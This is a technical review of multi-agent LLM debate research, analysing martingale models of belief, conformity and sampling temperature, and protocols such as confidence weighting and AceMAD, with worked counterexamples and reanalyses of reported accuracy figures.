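Another experiment made agents choose an answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they had written any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that later changed their answers, this immediate choice matched the eventual answer 65% of the time in debate but only 22% of the time under reflection. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma.

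When agents change their minds, they therefore often seem to do so before working through the problem again, which fits copying better than independent checking. But the model had already processed the peer's whole message, so it could also have quickly and correctly recognized that the peer's solution was better. The timing of the change doesn't show whether it was justified.

### Noise, conformity and biased consensus

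*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) studied how randomness in the agents' answers affects what they agree on. Sampling temperature controls this randomness. A model nearly always produces its most likely text at a low temperature and produces less likely text more often as the temperature rises.

In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios, with bias measured by the percentage they allocated to US companies. In another, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two responses was better, with bias measured by how far they favoured responses from their own model. At low temperatures, modest initial biases became a biased consensus within one or two rounds, and performance got worse. The groups resisted the bias better at higher temperatures.

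The study measured choices and performance, not belief in a correct answer, so it does not test the martingale property directly. But its explanation assumes a process with drift. Okawa uses a model from physics in which each agent chooses between two options, coded as +1 and −1. If m is the average choice, then in a large group

m(next round) = tanh[β(J × m + h)]

Here J is the strength of conformity, h is the agents' own bias and β is larger when there is less noise.

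Suppose the agents have no bias of their own and 60% of them choose the first option, so that m = 0.2. If βJ is 1.5, the share choosing it grows to 65% in the next round, then 71%, and eventually about 93%. If βJ is 0.5, the share falls to 55% in the next round and keeps moving toward an even split. Under neutral copying, the expected share would stay at 60%. The tipping point in this model is at βJ = 1, although Okawa finds a more gradual change in groups of realistic size.

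This kind of conformity can amplify correct answers as well as biased ones. The two effects could cancel on average over a balanced test set and leave accuracy unchanged, as in the example at the start of this section. A researcher would then need the regression on prior belief to detect them.

Temperature also matters for the debate theorem, because the Dirichlet model assumes that agents answer in proportion to their beliefs. If a single token decides between two answers and the model's unadjusted probability for the correct one is 0.6, the agent gives the correct answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.1.

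If five identical agents, each with weights 3 and 2, count such answers, their expected next belief in the first answer is 0.60 at a temperature of 1, 0.65 at 0.5 and 0.79 at 0.1. With weights 2 and 3, the expected beliefs are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.21. Beliefs therefore have no drift at a temperature of 1, but at lower temperatures they drift towards whichever answer is already ahead.

Choi and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which suits the theorem, but they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability. When one option has a probability above 0.9, this rule always selects it. Real answers usually follow many tokens of reasoning, so the effect of either setting on an agent's final answer is harder to calculate than in this example. Researchers can easily measure it by asking the same question many times at each setting before the debate begins.

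## Changes to debate that give the expected belief a direction

Debate between identical agents has no drift in the Dirichlet model because right and wrong answers spread by the same rule. Suppose an agent has belief p in the correct answer and total weight S. If the answers it sees add a total weight of W, of which C goes to the correct answer, its belief changes by

(C − p × W) / (S + W)

If W is fixed, the expected change is positive exactly when the correct answer's expected share of the new weight is greater than p. Among identical agents, a fraction p of answers are correct on average, so counting all answers equally gives the correct one an expected share of p. For belief in the correct answer to rise in expectation, correct answers must have more influence than their frequency gives them. That requires a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the proposals below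 differ mainly in where they get it.

### Locking in correct answers

Choi and colleagues first tried the most direct signal, the answer key. Once an agent answers correctly, it repeats that answer in every later round, while agents with wrong answers can still change them, so the number of correct agents can rise but never fall.

After five rounds of fully connected debate among Qwen2.5-7B agents, the vote averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a vote without debate. On Formal Logic, locking raised the vote's accuracy from 50.0% to 68.3%. On arithmetic, however, accuracy with locking was 94%, below the initial vote's 99%. If the initial answers had been locked, any correct majority would have remained a majority, so they presumably were not locked.

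This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, and Choi and colleagues present it as an upper bound. Part of that bound comes from lucky guesses. On a question with two options, an agent that guessed at random in each of five rounds would have a 97% chance of choosing the right answer at least once, and would then be locked into it. The real agents evidently did not guess afresh each round, because locking raised accuracy on the two-option HH-RLHF test only from 50.7% to 59.7%.

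### Following the majority

Choi and colleagues then used the group's majority answer in place of the answer key. Under the "Conformist" rule, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority keeps it. Under the "Follower" rule, each agent adopts the majority's answer with probability 30% and otherwise responds as usual.

These rules push beliefs towards whichever answer is ahead. If five independent agents have a belief of 0.6, their majority is right 68.3% of the time, so a Follower agent whose ordinary responses stay 60% accurate has an expected accuracy of

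0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.683 = 0.625

If the agents start at 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.375. Following the majority therefore helps on questions that the agents usually get right and does equal harm on questions that they get wrong just as often. It raises average accuracy only if the first kind is more common or has more room for improvement.

After two rounds, the vote was right 76.25% of the time with Conformist and 76.29% with Follower. Both beat unmodified debate, which scored 73.3% in this comparison, but neither beat a plain vote, which scored 76.9%. We should expect this from rules whose only signal is the vote, because if every agent followed the majority every time, the group would repeat the result of its first vote.

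After five rounds, Follower was on average 4.9 percentage points more accurate than unmodified debate, mainly because it prevented a loss of accuracy. About 90% of that lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K, the two benchmarks on which unmodified debate had lost most of the initial vote's accuracy.

### Weighting answers by confidence

A group could also listen more to agents that are confident in their answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* has each agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. In the paper's theory, confidence is a number between 0 and 1, and each answer adds its confidence, instead of 1, to the weight for that answer.

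The paper's theorem states that belief in the correct answer is then a submartingale for identical, fully connected agents, provided that confidence is positively correlated with correctness. Formally, the correct answers' share of the expected confidence must be at least p, or equivalently, an agent's average confidence must be at least as high when it is right as when it is wrong.

The proof has a gap because it replaces the expected value of C/W, the correct answer's share of the new weight, with E[C]/E[W]. The two generally differ when W is random. The proof also averages the share separately from the size of the belief's step, although both depend on the same confidence scores.

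A counterexample with one agent shows that the gap matters. The agent sees only its own answer, which makes it a fully connected group of one. Its total weight is 0.1 and its belief is 0.5. When it is right, its confidence is 0.01 or 1 with equal probability, and when it is wrong, its confidence is always 0.45. Its average confidence is higher when it is right (0.505) than when it is wrong, so the theorem's assumption holds.

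| Answer | Probability | Weight added | Next belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | 0.25 | 1 | 0.955 |
| Right, with low confidence | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.545 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.091 |
| Expected value | | | 0.420 |

The expected belief falls from 0.5 to 0.42, but the formula in the proof gives 0.519. A larger group does not remove the problem. With two such agents that answer independently and see each other's answers, the expected belief falls to about 0.43.

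For a single agent, the drift works out as

p × (1 − p) × (average of w/(S + w) when right − average of w/(S + w) when wrong)

where w is the confidence. The fraction w/(S + w) rises ever more slowly as w grows, so going from 0.45 to 1 adds less influence than going from 0.45 to 0.01 removes. Confidence that swings between extremes therefore has less influence than steady confidence with the same average. The effect weakens as agents become firmer. In this example the drift is negative until the total weight reaches about 4, and with a total weight of 5 the expected belief rises, but only to 0.5004.

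The theorem holds under the stronger assumption that, for every confidence level, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed it, and that agents choose their answers and scores independently given the record. Consider one answer with confidence w, and let R be the total confidence of the others. The answer's expected contribution to the drift is the formula above with S + R in place of S. Since w/(S + R + w) increases with w, its average can't be lower for right answers than for wrong ones, so no answer's expected contribution is negative.

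The added condition holds if answers given with more confidence are at least as likely to be right as answers given with less. This is close to the paper's verbal description of its assumption. The counterexample violates it, because answers with a confidence of 0.01 are always right and answers with a confidence of 0.45 are always wrong. Another repair is to rescale the scores to add up to the same total in every round, provided the rescaled scores still favour correct answers. This fixes W and makes the two ratios equal.

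Both repairs have to work on each question separately, which ordinary calibration does not guarantee. Agents that state a confidence of 0.9 on questions they get right 90% of the time, and 0.3 on questions they get right 30% of the time, are perfectly calibrated. But on any one question their right and wrong answers carry the same confidence, so the expected belief does not drift.

### What confidence training achieved

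The researchers used reinforcement learning rather than having the agents add up weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state calibrated confidence and to answer correctly after reading other agents' answers and scores. The direction therefore comes from answer keys used in training, and the agents need no key during debate. At one stage the agents learned to ignore each other and output only an answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced".

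Training made confidence a better indicator of whether an answer was right. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. These comparisons mix answers to different questions, so they don't show how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

Across the six benchmarks, debate with confidence was more accurate than a plain vote by an average of 1.3 percentage points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The vote apparently came from untrained agents, so some of this gain may come from the training rather than the exchange of confidence. A control group had the same kind of training without the reward for calibration. When both groups began with varied answers, the reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

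The paper's sample debate suggests that agents respond to more than confidence scores. Five agents consider which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two say waning crescent (confidence 2 and 3), two say full (both confidence 3), and one correctly says third quarter (confidence 2). Weighting the answers by confidence would reduce the correct answer's share from 1/5 to 2/13. Nevertheless, one of the agents that said "full" switches to the correct answer, explaining that the reasoning for it was particularly strong.

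### Starting from more varied answers

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* also proposes changing the debate's starting point without changing the drift. The method samples ten answers and begins the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the probability that at least one agent starts with the correct answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

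The supporting theorem assumes that a debate with more distinct starting answers is at least as likely to succeed. This assumption can fail if the agents just count answers. Suppose six of the ten sampled answers are correct and two different wrong answers appear twice each. Five answers picked at random contain three correct ones on average. Taking one of each distinct answer first and picking the other two at random lowers the average to 2.4. The method gives rare answers more influence, which helps when the correct answer is rare and hurts when it is common.

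The results were mixed, as this suggests. Compared with a plain vote, varied starting answers raised accuracy by 4.5 points for Llama on ARC-Challenge science questions, but lowered it on the full MMLU test by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The method samples twice as many answers as the five-agent vote, so a vote among ten would be a fairer comparison.

### Training agents to judge competing solutions

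In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu and colleagues give each agent's private critique of the debate a fixed total weight m, divided among the possible answers. The critique's advantage δ is the weight it is expected to put on the correct answer, minus m × p, the amount it would put there if it merely repeated the agent's present belief. Under the neighbour-average condition, the votes cancel out and

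drift = δ / (S + m + weight added by the votes)

Suppose an agent with weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one sees five answers that add one each, and its critique has a total weight of 1. If the critique puts an average of 0.8 on the correct answer, then δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the drift is 0.2/11, about 0.018. If it puts only 0.5 there, the drift is −0.009. A critique helps only if the average share of its weight on the correct answer is higher than the agent's current belief in that answer, which becomes harder as the belief rises.

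The drift also shrinks as weight accumulates. Liu and colleagues prove that gains from a constant advantage grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the critique in the example always puts 0.8 of its weight on the correct answer, the agent's mean belief is 0.618 after one round and 0.646 after five, and it approaches 0.8 in the limit.

Agents whose critiques differ will have different beliefs by the next round, so the neighbour-average condition generally fails after that. The calculation of the mean still works for identical agents, by the same induction used to show that average accuracy stays constant on fixed networks.

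Whether training makes δ positive is an empirical question. The paper's proposition titled "Training increases critique advantage" assumes that it does and derives only the rise in belief. To train the critique, Liu and colleagues have a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, show it two of them, and reward it for a correct final answer. In the more successful version, the two solutions support the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order, so the model cannot succeed consistently by always trusting the first solution.

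This study compares voting and debate for the same trained model, which separates the effect of communication from that of better initial answers. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with five agents and one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Self-debate training: vote | Self-debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
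| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Averaged across benchmarks, debate lowered the largest model's accuracy slightly after ordinary training and raised it by 4.9 points after self-debate training. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, although one has 500 questions and the others have 30 or 40. The gain on the large benchmark was only 0.2 points, and weighting every question equally would reduce the overall gain to about 1.3 points. The small benchmarks are also harder, so debate may help most where initial answers are often wrong, but the pattern could also be partly noise.

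### Rewarding agents that predict their peers

On some questions most agents share a misconception, so their confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right. *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, by a different group also cited as Liu and colleagues, proposes a protocol called AceMAD for these cases. Each agent privately reports its own belief and predicts the average belief of its peers. The agent's score is 1 minus the squared difference between its prediction and the actual average. After each round, the protocol multiplies the agent's influence by e^(2 × score), and the final decision uses the squares of these influences.

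The idea is that an agent that sees through a trick question can also foresee that others will fall for it, while the others wrongly expect everyone to agree with them. Suppose four agents have a belief of 0.1 in the correct answer and a fifth has 0.9. The fifth correctly predicts that its peers average 0.1 and scores 1. Each of the four also predicts 0.1, but its peers average 0.3, so it scores 0.92. If beliefs and predictions stay the same, the fifth agent gains enough influence to decide the answer after five rounds.

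However, the score does not depend on which answer is true. If the four are right and the fifth is wrong but correctly expects its peers to disagree, the numbers are the same and the protocol overturns a correct majority. If the fifth agent is right but expects its peers to agree with it, it scores −0.28 and loses influence quickly. The protocol therefore favours agents that correctly expect to be in the minority, which helps only if such agents are usually right.

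The proof assumes that the agent with the correct answer predicts its peers perfectly on average while the others do not, that its expected lead in score never falls below some fixed amount, and that no agent's belief changes during the debate. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one agent in five a critical-thinking persona and a higher sampling temperature, and called it the truth-holder. Those settings make it more likely to differ from the group, but don't ensure that it is right or predicts its peers well.

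The main theorem is also too strong. Under it, the group's weighted belief in the correct answer rises in expectation by at least a fixed amount Δ > 0 in every round. That can't continue indefinitely, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the expected belief started at 0.2 and rose by 0.05 per round, it would reach 1.05 after 17 rounds.

The appendix proves a weaker result, that the drift is positive but shrinks as one side's share of the influence approaches zero. The proof also requires the growth rate of influence to be small enough, and the permitted rate shrinks towards zero. With a fixed rate, noise in the scores can reverse the drift. Suppose the truth-holder has 90% of the influence and either leads by 0.5 in score or trails by 0.4, with equal probability. It leads on average, but at the rate of 2 used in the experiments, its share either rises to 96% or falls to 80%, an average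 of 88%.

A separate theorem shows that the predictions and scores give an observer at least as much information as an ordinary debate. An ideal decision-maker can't do worse with more information, but the theorem doesn't show that AceMAD's formula uses the extra information well.

With GPT-4o-mini on six sets of hard questions, AceMAD scored 39.0% after two rounds, 43.3% after three and 40.8% after five. The best ordinary debate scored 29.6%. The published three-round average is 49.9%, but the six scores behind it average 43.3%, which reduces AceMAD's lead from 20.3 percentage points to 13.6. A version that set each agent's influence by its confidence instead of its predictions about its peers scored 34.0%, so predicting peers added about nine points.

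More rounds did not reliably improve accuracy. With the larger Qwen3-235B, accuracy fell from 62.7% after two rounds to 53.0% after five, about the same as one agent working alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that truth-holders eventually give in to the majority, a possibility the proof leaves out by assuming that beliefs stay fixed.

### Hard questions and the comparison with voting

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues argue that even ordinary debate is better than voting on hard questions, where it matters most. On these questions, a vote among five agents was right 14.0% of the time and fully connected debate 22.1%. To choose the questions, they ran a single agent five times on each and kept those it got right in fewer than 40% of the runs (at most once). They then checked by hand that the failures reflected systematic misconceptions.

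Selecting questions by failure can favour debate in two ways. The first is regression to the mean. An agent with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly gets at most one of five runs right 19% of the time, and will usually do better on its next attempts. If the vote had reused the runs that selected the questions, debate would have had an advantage just from generating new answers. But a vote with at most one correct answer in five would almost never be right, so the vote's 14.0% accuracy suggests that it used new answers too.

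The second effect would remain even with entirely new answers. A vote picks a minority answer less often than individual agents do, so undoing that effect looks like an improvement when the minority is right. If five independent agents chose between two answers, each with a belief of 0.28 in the right one, their vote would be right 14.0% of the time. If they then copied each other neutrally until they reached consensus, the vote would be right 28% of the time, more than the measured 22.1%, without any drift.

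A single agent's accuracy on new answers is therefore a better baseline than the vote. In the paper's main results, whose baselines differ somewhat from those above, a single GPT-4o-mini agent scored 20.1%, the vote 19.0% and fully connected debate 28.6%. If the single agent's answers were also new, neutral copying would leave the score near 20%, so it can't explain the whole gain.

The two explanations apply to different benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the vote scored 17.9%, a single agent 31.9% and debate 33.6%, so most of debate's gain over voting only brought accuracy back to the level of a single agent. On ARC-Challenge, a single agent scored 20.4% and debate 41.7%, which is good evidence that the agents moved towards the truth.

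Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the questions on which single agents do well, so this result is not evidence that debate is better overall. A rule that always chose the second most common answer would also beat voting on many of the selected questions, but it would do terribly on the ones left out. Researchers would need results for both kinds of question to decide between debate and voting when they don't know how difficult a question is.

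### A model in which debate beats voting

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which language models judge the quality of answers. Their proof that debate can beat a vote assumes the hidden-concept model.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* restates the model as one in which an agent's next response depends only on the concept, not directly on the question or the earlier debate. Peers can therefore influence an agent only by changing which concept it considers likely.

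Because responses count according to how well they fit each concept, one good argument can outweigh several bad ones. Suppose an agent considers two concepts equally likely. One response is 20 times as probable under the true concept as under the false one, and four others are each twice as probable under the false one. The odds in favour of the true concept are then

20 / 2⁴ = 1.25

and the agent gives it a probability of 0.56. In the Dirichlet model, the same five responses would count as one vote against four.

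The strong response here is a correct seed, but a seed alone does not guarantee that the agent will favor the true concept. If the four other responses were each three times as probable under the false concept as under the true one, the odds for the true concept would be 20/3⁴, or about 0.25, which is a probability of only 0.20. The theorem needs its further regularity conditions to rule out such cases.

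The models of Hu and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues differ most in what a response can reveal.

| | Choi and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a response contributes | One vote, whatever its content | Evidence, according to how well it fits each concept |
| Source of information about the truth | The starting weights only | A correct seed among the first responses |
| Treatment of a strong minority argument | Counts as a minority | Can outweigh the majority |
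| Result | No drift under the neighbour-average condition | Debate beats the initial vote under further conditions |

Real debates probably fall between the two models. The agents that Batra and colleagues tested responded to reasoning, which the Dirichlet model can't reproduce, but they did so even on questions with no correct answer. A response can therefore seem to them to fit without being true. Agents in Hu and colleagues' model would also become too confident if they treated matching responses from copies of one language model as independent evidence.

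Hu and colleagues reported higher accuracy than majority voting on several benchmarks. They also stop a debate once a statistical model's estimate of the distribution of the judges' correct rate barely changes between rounds. This saves computation, but the judges can settle on a wrong answer.

### A leader that asks only when unsure

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* aims to limit debate to cases where Hu and colleagues' conditions are likely to hold. A leader model first answers alone. If any part of its answer had a low probability, or if the probability was spread over many possible next words, a peer challenges the answer. If the leader's confidence is still low, it receives input from a supporting peer and then possibly from an expert.

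This design generally breaks the neighbour-average condition, so the martingale theorem no longer applies, but the leader's belief won't necessarily improve. The asymmetry can move the leader's expected belief up or down, depending on the peer's quality. In the Dirichlet model, a leader with weights 3 and 2 starts with a belief of 0.6. If it counts its own answer and one from a peer with a belief of 0.8, its expected belief rises to 0.629. If the peer's belief is 0.4, the leader's expected belief falls to 0.571.

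The paper's own guarantee of improvement comes from three other assumptions. When the leader is unsure, the peers it consults supply a correct seed with probability at least ρ. A seed raises the leader's chance of being right by at least δ. Without a seed, consulting peers does no harm on average. The gain in accuracy is then at least

P(leader is unsure) × ρ × δ

For example, if the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, finds a seed in half of those cases and gains 20 percentage points from each seed, its overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. The algebra is sound, but the third assumption excludes the main danger, that a persuasive but wrong peer misleads an unsure leader. Researchers could test this assumption by measuring how often unsure leaders abandon correct answers.

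The experiments support a different part of the argument, that the leader's uncertainty identifies questions it is likely to get wrong. Across 2,000 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.5% when every part of the answer had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when some part had a probability below 0.5.

The protocol was only slightly more accurate than voting. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers, a difference of four problems. With GPT-4.1-mini, the scores were 74.2% and 73.8%. The protocol used far fewer tokens, about 1,100 per problem with Gemini compared with 5,200 for the vote. When the researchers ran the protocol five times and took a vote, accuracy reached 88.0% with about as many tokens as the ordinary vote.

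### Why an upward drift can stop short of the truth

If a protocol makes belief in the correct answer a submartingale, the convergence theorem still applies. The belief settles, and the mean of its final value is at least the starting belief, but the final value can be below 1. For example, a belief that starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, halving the step each round, never passes 0.6.

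A group can also reach a wrong consensus despite a constant pull towards the truth. Modify neutral copying so that one agent at a time adopts an answer, and each agent with the correct answer is 1.5 times as likely to be copied as one with a wrong answer. The expected share of correct agents rises at every step until all agree. Yet if one agent in five starts out correct, the group ends in agreement on the correct answer with probability

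(1 − 1/1.5) / (1 − 1/1.5⁵) = 0.38

and on a wrong one with probability 0.62. Once every agent is wrong, there is no correct answer left to copy, and the drift is zero from then on. Such a group needs new evidence or fresh attempts at the question.

To guarantee that the belief reaches the truth, the drift must not fade before the belief gets there. Since a belief can't exceed 1, its drifts over a whole debate add up to at most 1 minus the starting belief, on average. Suppose a belief starts at 0.6 and its drift is at least 0.01 whenever it is below 0.95. Then it spends at most 0.4/0.01 = 40 rounds below 0.95 on average, and must eventually settle at 0.95 or higher. Requiring a minimum drift only below a threshold is a version of AceMAD's fixed drift that a probability can satisfy.

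In the Dirichlet model, the drift can't stay above a fixed positive minimum, because each answer moves beliefs less than the one before. The belief may still approach 1 if the drift shrinks slowly enough, but this can take extremely long. Suppose identical agents take turns, and a correct answer adds a weight of 1 while a wrong one adds 0.9. If the correct answer starts with a weight of 3 and the wrong one with 2, the first answer raises the expected belief from 0.6 to only 0.603. The belief is certain to approach 1 in the long run, but halving its distance from 1 takes about 1,000 times as many answers as the group has already given.
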